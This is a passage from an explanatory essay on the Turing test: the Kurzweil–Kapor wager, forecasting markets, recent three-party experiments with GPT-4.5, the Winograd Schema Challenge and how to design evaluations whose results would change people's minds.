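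Forecasters may also doubt that the official test will take place. In July 2025 a play-money market on the website Manifold, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, put Kurzweil's chance at 60%. Bets on him succeed only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so traders had to consider whether the foundation would hold the test as well as whether a machine could pass it.

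### Conditions the experiments have not met

| | Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Metaculus adversarial question | Three-party experiments, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation time | 2 hours with each witness | At least 2 hours in a row | 5 or 15 minutes with two witnesses at once |
| Judges | 3 people chosen by the committee | Experts on current AI | Undergraduates and paid online participants |
| Human witnesses | 3 strangers to the judges | Experts on current AI | 1 ordinary participant in each game |
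| Verdict | Human or machine for each witness, plus a ranking | Any format that shows who seemed more human | Which of the two is the human |
| Pass mark | 2 of 3 judges fooled, and a median rank at least equal to that of 2 of the 3 people | Half of the judges find the AI more human than at least 20% of the people | Win rate not significantly below 50%, with ELIZA's significantly below |
| Who decides | The committee | Metaculus administrators | The researchers |

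The experiments satisfy neither set of rules. They lacked the wager's two-hour interviews, committee-chosen panel, three human witnesses, ranking and session of at least three trials. They also lacked the Metaculus question's two-hour conversation and experts on both sides, although GPT-4.5's score was high enough. When a test has only one human witness, the question requires the AI to seem more human than that person to at least half of the judges, and GPT-4.5 did so in 73% of its games.

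The difference in length could matter a great deal. At the pace of the fifteen-minute games, a two-hour interview would contain about 88 replies instead of eleven, and probably more, since the judge would have only one conversation to manage. If one reply in a hundred gives a machine away, it has a 90% chance of getting through eleven replies undetected but only a 41% chance of getting through 88. The risk would probably change during the interview. The machine would have more invented details to contradict after an hour than after five minutes, but a judge who is convinced early may stop looking for mistakes.

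### A forecast that includes a Turing test

News reports often quote another Metaculus forecast, from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its rules combine a Turing test with three other conditions. The system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- do well on the Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Marcus once recommended
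- match the 75th percentile of human students on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the exam pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

On 31 August 2025, the median date was 19 April 2027. By mid-2026, about 1,800 people had made forecasts on the Metaculus question. The median date was then 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029.

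These forecasts are for when a system will meet all four conditions, not just the Turing test. Someone might choose 2027 because they think models already pass the conversation test but will struggle with the game, or because they think the game is easy and the conversation test is hard.

People disagree about which of the four conditions is delaying the result. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, argued that the Turing test was the hardest because it was the only one with an opponent. By February 2026, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick thought only the Atari game was left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Even if he is right about each condition, those are three different models, and the question requires a single system to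 meet all four conditions.

Judged by its score alone, GPT-4.5 has a good claim to have met the Turing test condition, because it beat the 50% mark for the silver medal. But Metaculus administrators have interpreted the condition as requiring "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". They based this on transcripts from earlier contests, in which judges tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas. Jones and Bergen did not select their interrogators for knowledge of AI, so Mollick's claim is doubtful under this interpretation.

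A Loebner contest could have settled the matter, but the last one took place in 2019. Metaculus also asked *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* and resolved the question as "Ambiguous". Because nobody was holding the contest, a forecaster could have been right about the technology and still had the question left unresolved.

### What the rules left to argument

Kurzweil's case for the test assumes a competent judge, and Kapor's prediction assumes a smart one determined to expose the machine. The rules of their bet require neither, because they leave the choice of judges to the committee. They also don't require judges to practise or receive feedback on their verdicts. The Metaculus question does require expertise, but its rules don't say how to determine who counts as an expert, and someone who knows how AI systems fail may not have practised questioning one alongside a real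 person.

The wager restricts what help a judge can have. Judges must be human, and Kurzweil's definition of a human excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including through "the use of an external computer". This seems to bar judges from running the conversation through GPTZero, which detected the models in the five-minute games far better than people did. Taken literally, the definition might also exclude people who regularly use chatbots at work. That was a remote concern in 2002, but it could make suitable judges harder to find by 2029.

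Neither set of rules bans a persona prompt. In the wager, both the machine and the human witnesses may invent their histories, so the humans could play characters too. However, the committee writes the machine's instructions, and its main duty is to prevent cheating. Kurzweil's representative could defend a persona as an invented history, which the rules permit, while Kapor's could object that telling the machine to claim ignorance protects it from the questions the test depends on. If they disagreed, the third member might have the deciding vote.

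Someone also has to organise the test. Anyone who calls for a session of the wager before the final one in 2029 must provide or raise the money, and the Long Now Foundation need not hold more than two early sessions. A session of three trials would take about 126 hours of people's time, 72 for the judges and 54 for the human witnesses, so cost is probably a smaller obstacle than finding someone with a reason to arrange it. A company that makes chatbots might want the publicity, but the test would also draw attention to how well its product can deceive people.

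### A clear rule with a disputed meaning

In 2029 it should still be easy to count whether two out of three judges called a machine human, but it is less certain what that would show about intelligence. In *Bet 1*, Kurzweil argued that no set of tricks, and no method simpler than those underlying human intelligence, could pass a properly designed test. If a language model passes because it has learned to imitate people from their writing, he will win the bet without having shown that this premise is true.

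A win for Kapor could be just as hard to interpret. He would win if no machine passed an official session by the end of 2029. That could happen even if a machine was capable of passing, if nobody arranged an early session and the final one went badly for a trivial reason, such as the wrong writing style. We would learn nothing from that about whether a machine needs a body or human experiences.

The Winograd schemas have already lost much of their meaning in this way. Even the people who promoted the puzzles no longer accept a high score as proof of common sense, though a model's score is still easy to check and still counts towards "weakly general AI".

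The wager includes a way to respond if this happens to the Turing test. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change the rules if they find them inconsistent with Turing's intention of "determining human-level intelligence in a machine", and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable. They could, for example, require expert judges if they decided that a machine without human-level intelligence could fool ordinary ones. The revised test might be better evidence of intelligence, but it would no longer be the test the two men agreed to bet on in 2002.

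## How can a test be chosen in advance so that passing it still counts?

Kurzweil and Kapor agreed in advance on how to decide their bet, but not on how much the outcome should change anyone's view of machine intelligence. A test meant to settle a dispute needs both kinds of agreement. We call a result a signpost if people name it in advance as evidence for one side. It is hard to choose a signpost that people will still take seriously after a machine has reached it.

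### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern tried to replace the Turing test with one that would be harder to fake, that ordinary adults would find easy, and that anyone could mark. They objected that Turing's game requires the machine to deceive, and that free conversation makes deception easier. A program can dodge a question with a joke, and two people who read the same transcript may disagree about whether it passed.

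"The Winograd Schema Challenge" proposed pairs of pronoun puzzles like the one about the parade permit, in which changing one word changes the answer. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a simple rule such as choosing the first person or thing mentioned gives the right answer only half the time. The designers called the puzzles "Google-proof" because they expected a large collection of text to be little help in solving them.

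At the only competition, in 2016, the best program scored 58%. NYU's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge* records that, under the contest's rules, the organisers awarded no prizes and held no second round. Scores then rose quickly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November on the standard set of 273 puzzles. It concludes that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as its designers intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

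Several people had warned the designers. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without any understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a system's success would be enough to convince them that it was intelligent.

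A written answer to Boutilier's question would have been useful in 2019. Levesque and colleagues had required that when people pass the test, "we would say they were thinking". That is a reasonable description of how people solve the puzzles, but it doesn't show how a machine would. Kocijan and colleagues now warn against assuming that a machine must solve them the way a person does.

### Six decisions to make beforehand

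A procedure that might have caught the problem has six steps:

1. Name the two hypotheses that the result should separate.
2. Ask each side how likely a pass is if its own view is right.
3. List the cheap ways to pass, and decide whether a pass by each would count.
4. Fix the judges, duration, permitted instructions, threshold and manipulation check.
5. State how far a pass and a failure would each move belief.
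6. Set a date for reviewing the test, early enough to withdraw it before anyone knows the result.

The two sides have to choose the test together, since either can easily reject a test that the other designs alone. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe how opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar effort by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity.

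### What the test should separate

Turing never specified two hypotheses that his game should distinguish. Later writers have used a pass as evidence of understanding, wide ability or humanlikeness, and nobody can judge how informative the test is without first choosing which such claim it is meant to test.

Researchers who design psychological tests call this a problem of construct validity, which is how far a test measures what it is said to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI and criticised the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes their warning that presenting a benchmark as general-purpose is "ultimately dangerous and deceptive".

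Later reviews suggest the problem is common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend stating what the definition leaves out and measuring its parts separately. People who disagree about a definition can still agree on some exclusions, for example that repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning.

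A clear definition also helps designers notice gaps in a test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31% concerned how reliably it performs. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. By contrast, interrogators in the Turing test can ask about anything, but the rules don't require them to test the ability in question.

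Another check is whether scores agree with an outside measure of the same quality. For the Turing test, researchers would have to test whether models that win more games are also better at, say, learning unfamiliar tasks. Jones and Bergen tested too few models to show this.

### How informative is a pass?

A test can have a clear definition and still be useless in a particular dispute, because both sides expect the same result. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to measure this for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked people how likely an event was, and how their answer to a larger question would change if it happened. Applied to a test, their score is:

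value of information = P(pass) × shift after a pass + P(failure) × shift after a failure

The "shift" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The researchers then divide the score by the highest one possible, which is the score for learning the answer to the larger question. The result ranges from 0%, where the person would learn nothing about the question from the event, to 100%, where the event would settle it. An event that would completely change someone's mind still scores low if they think it almost certainly won't happen.

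One of the events scored as evidence on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was a machine winning the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, then the most upvoted AI question on Metaculus with a deadline around 2030. Eight superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting, on average gave a machine a 43% chance of winning, and five experts worried about AI gave it 57%. The bet scored 0.27% with the superforecasters and 0.15% with the experts. The two groups put the risk of extinction at about 0.25% and 17% respectively, and the bet's result would have done little to narrow that gap.

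The highest-scoring event with a 2030 deadline was AI systems preventing large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. It scored 3.55% with the superforecasters, but most of that came from one person who would have raised their estimate a hundredfold. The groups were so small that the differences between events were not statistically significant. The bet's low scores also concern extinction, so they don't rule out a pass being evidence of intelligence.

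Before a test, each side of a dispute can state how likely a pass is if its own view is right. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass would favor one view over the other. Nobody asked for these numbers before the 2025 experiments, so each critic could decide afterwards how much a pass counted as evidence.

A sceptic might say that a pass is very likely even if he is right, so that he can ignore one later. But a failure could then count against him. Suppose he gives a pass a 95% chance if he is right, and his opponent gives it an 85% chance if she is. A failure then has a 5% chance on his view and a 15% chance on hers, so it would count against him by a factor of three.

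### Cheap ways to pass

When McCaslin and colleagues turned experts' ideas into forecasting questions, the writers considered how a question might resolve "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason. The designers of a Turing test can do the same by listing ways to pass without the ability they care about. If that ability is general intelligence, the 2025 experiments and the Winograd challenge suggest a list like this:

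| Way to pass | Why it is a concern | Should a pass count? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character who claims to know little | Raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% | No |
| Facing judges who stick to small talk | The most common strategy in 2025 | No |
| Training on past games to copy human style | Made a 14-billion-parameter model seem more human | No |
| Learning the puzzle format from thousands of examples | Helped models solve Winograd schemas | No |
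| Using a calculator or search engine | People use them at work too | Perhaps, if the human witness has them as well |

The persona takes the least effort of these. In UC San Diego's account of the experiments, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt the models to be indistinguishable from humans. If supporters and critics had decided in 2024 whether a pass with such a prompt would count, much of the later argument would have been unnecessary.

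No list of ways to pass without the ability will be complete, so each side should also allow for one that nobody has thought of. This limits how much evidence any test can provide. If a machine without the ability has a 5% chance of passing in some unlisted way, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't be higher than 20, however well the designers deal with everything on the list.

### Fixing the conditions

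Turing left most of the conditions open, so organisers could choose a short conversation and a low threshold, then announce a pass.

The list of easy ways to pass shows which test conditions matter. If judges might only make small talk, for example, they need practice, feedback and a reason to ask harder questions. The designers should also record the machine's exact instructions before the first game. They can set the pass threshold at the lower limit of an equivalence test.

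ELIZA is too easy to detect to be the only manipulation check. A stronger check would add a small language model, trained specifically for the test, that both sides agree lacks the ability in question. If that model passes, the test can't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

Some conditions make a test more convincing but harder to mark. In 2013 several researchers suggested that systems taking the Winograd Schema Challenge should have to explain their answers. The designers decided against this because they had no clear way to grade the explanations. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) similarly says that written explanations would probably introduce ambiguity. Kocijan and colleagues think that systems may have beaten the challenge sooner because it didn't require explanations, but that requiring them would have led to arguments about the grading.

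### A two-hour test in 2027

Suppose Ruth and Owen disagree about the strongest language model available in early 2027. Ruth thinks it has general ability, which they agree to define as learning an unfamiliar intellectual task from instructions about as well as an educated adult. Owen thinks it mainly reproduces patterns from its training text and would do clearly worse than an educated adult on such tasks. Ruth puts the chance that her view is right at 80%, and Owen puts the chance that she is right at 20%. The numbers in this example are invented.

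The design starts with a three-party test. Forty paid judges each practise on 20 games with feedback, then play five two-hour games, for a total of 200 two-hour games. Judges earn a bonus for every correct verdict. The machine may use a persona prompt. It passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is above 40%, which requires at least 94 wins under the normal approximation.

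This test is much harder than any that Jones and Bergen ran, and Ruth and Owen expect it to impress people. But a pass would barely change their own views, even though the test would take at least 400 hours from each side of the conversation. Ruth writes that if she is right, the machine has an 85% chance of passing, since a practised judge might still recognise its style. Owen writes that if he is right, it has an 80% chance, because he thinks imitating conversation is what it does well. With those probabilities, a pass would move Ruth from 80% to 81% and Owen from 20% to 21%.

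So they change the rules. The machine may no longer claim ignorance to avoid a question, and the judge must teach both witnesses several unfamiliar tasks, such as a card game invented that week. Owen lowers his figure to 40%. But Ruth also lowers hers, to 70%, because the judge still has to identify the human, and a capable machine could reveal itself by learning the card game too quickly. Failing for that reason would not be evidence against her view.

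Finally, they drop the requirement to seem human. The judge still questions a person and a machine for two hours without knowing which is which. Other people then decide which of the two handled the tasks better, using only the answers, after an editor has evened out spelling and style. The machine passes if they prefer its work in at least 94 of the 200 sessions. Ruth now gives it an 80% chance of passing if she is right, and Owen gives it a 10% chance if he is.

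| | Free conversation | Conversation with tasks | Graded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if Ruth is right | 85% | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of a pass if Owen is right | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.06 | 1.75 | 8 |
| Ruth's 80% after a pass | 81% | 88% | 97% |
| Owen's 20% after a pass | 21% | 30% | 67% |
| Ruth's 80% after a failure | 75% | 67% | 47% |
| Owen's 20% after a failure | 16% | 11% | 5% |
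| Value of information, as a share of the maximum | 0.3% | 7% | 40% |

The last row assumes an observer who starts at 50% and accepts both probabilities. By that measure, the graded tasks are more than 100 times as informative as the free conversation, with the same length and number of judges.

The graded version keeps Turing's hidden witnesses, live questions and comparison with a person, but it is no longer a Turing test, because nobody is trying to pass for human. This follows from what Ruth and Owen wanted to know. If they had disagreed about whether the model could impersonate someone for two hours, the free conversation would have been the right test and the graded tasks nearly useless.

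Even after a pass on a good test, they would still be some way apart, at 97% and 67%. Passing a second, independent test with the same likelihood ratio would take Owen from 67% to 94%. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly treats validity as a cumulative argument from several kinds of evidence.

Ruth and Owen agree on these rules in January, plan the test for October and set a review for 1 June. Before the review, they run the manipulation check with a small model trained on similar tasks. At the review, they each write down their probabilities again, separately. They have agreed to withdraw the test if the small model passes, or if the likelihood ratio of a pass has fallen below 3.

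Suppose the small model does unexpectedly well without quite passing, and Owen raises his estimate from 10% to 60%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.3, so they withdraw the test. Nobody can accuse Owen of rejecting it because he disliked the result, since there is no result yet. The Turing test never had such a review, although ELIZA gave the test's supporters a reason to hold one in the 1960s.

### When developers train for the test

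Any published test can become a training target, because companies want good scores and a developer who knows the rules can train a model on similar conversations or tasks. Davis and his colleagues saw no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas, but others did. Researchers also paid online workers to write about 44,000 similar puzzles, a collection called WinoGrande.

Keeping the questions secret helps against memorised answers but may not be enough. In June 2019 a system scored 89% on WNLI, a version of the Winograd task whose test questions came from an unreleased collection. The system could have done well without seeing those questions if it had learned to handle that type of puzzle.

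Ruth and Owen's tasks are harder to prepare for, because their judges invent them after the developer has finished training the model. But Davis could write only about three good Winograd schemas an hour, and judges who have to invent several new games or puzzles for every session may start to repeat themselves. A developer could also train a model on thousands of invented card games without knowing which ones the judges would choose.

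That kind of training is a problem only if it lets a model pass without having the ability. If the only way to prepare for the test is to become good at learning unfamiliar tasks, a model that has trained for it deserves its score. The check with a small trained model is meant to find out which is happening. It can't settle the matter completely, because a large company might find a shortcut that the organisers, with less money and computing power, missed. The procedure also can't force a developer to reveal what was in the training data. A test should therefore have one main use and then be replaced, although this will make results from different years hard to compare.

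### When a pass reveals a flaw

People can still change their minds if a pass teaches them something about the test, and the written record makes it easier to tell what they have learned. Suppose the machine passes the graded tasks in October and Owen then finds that the editors accidentally left clues about which answers were better. If he can show that a model without general ability also passes when it has those clues, he has a reason to change his 10% estimate. Raising it to 50% would reduce the likelihood ratio from 8 to 1.6, and his belief in Ruth's view would fall from 67% to 29%. Ruth could check his experiment and make the same correction.

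Critics of the Winograd results had evidence of this kind. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2021 study that blamed the high scores partly on lax marking, leftover patterns in the puzzles and leaks from training data. When the researchers corrected for these, existing models performed significantly worse. An earlier study found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 standard puzzles. In the tree example, where a storm brings a tree down through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, word association favors the roof because people often talk about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees.

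If Owen instead rejects the pass because the machine had trained on invented card games, the record will show whether he had considered this beforehand. If he had agreed that such a pass would count, he can still change his mind, but he has to admit that his earlier judgement was wrong and explain why. The same applies to Ruth if the machine fails and she blames the editors.

The procedure can't make the participants honest, and it doesn't commit anyone else. A commentator who never gave a probability can still call the result meaningless afterwards. Readers can ask what chance of a pass that commentator would have given before the test, but they can't check the answer.
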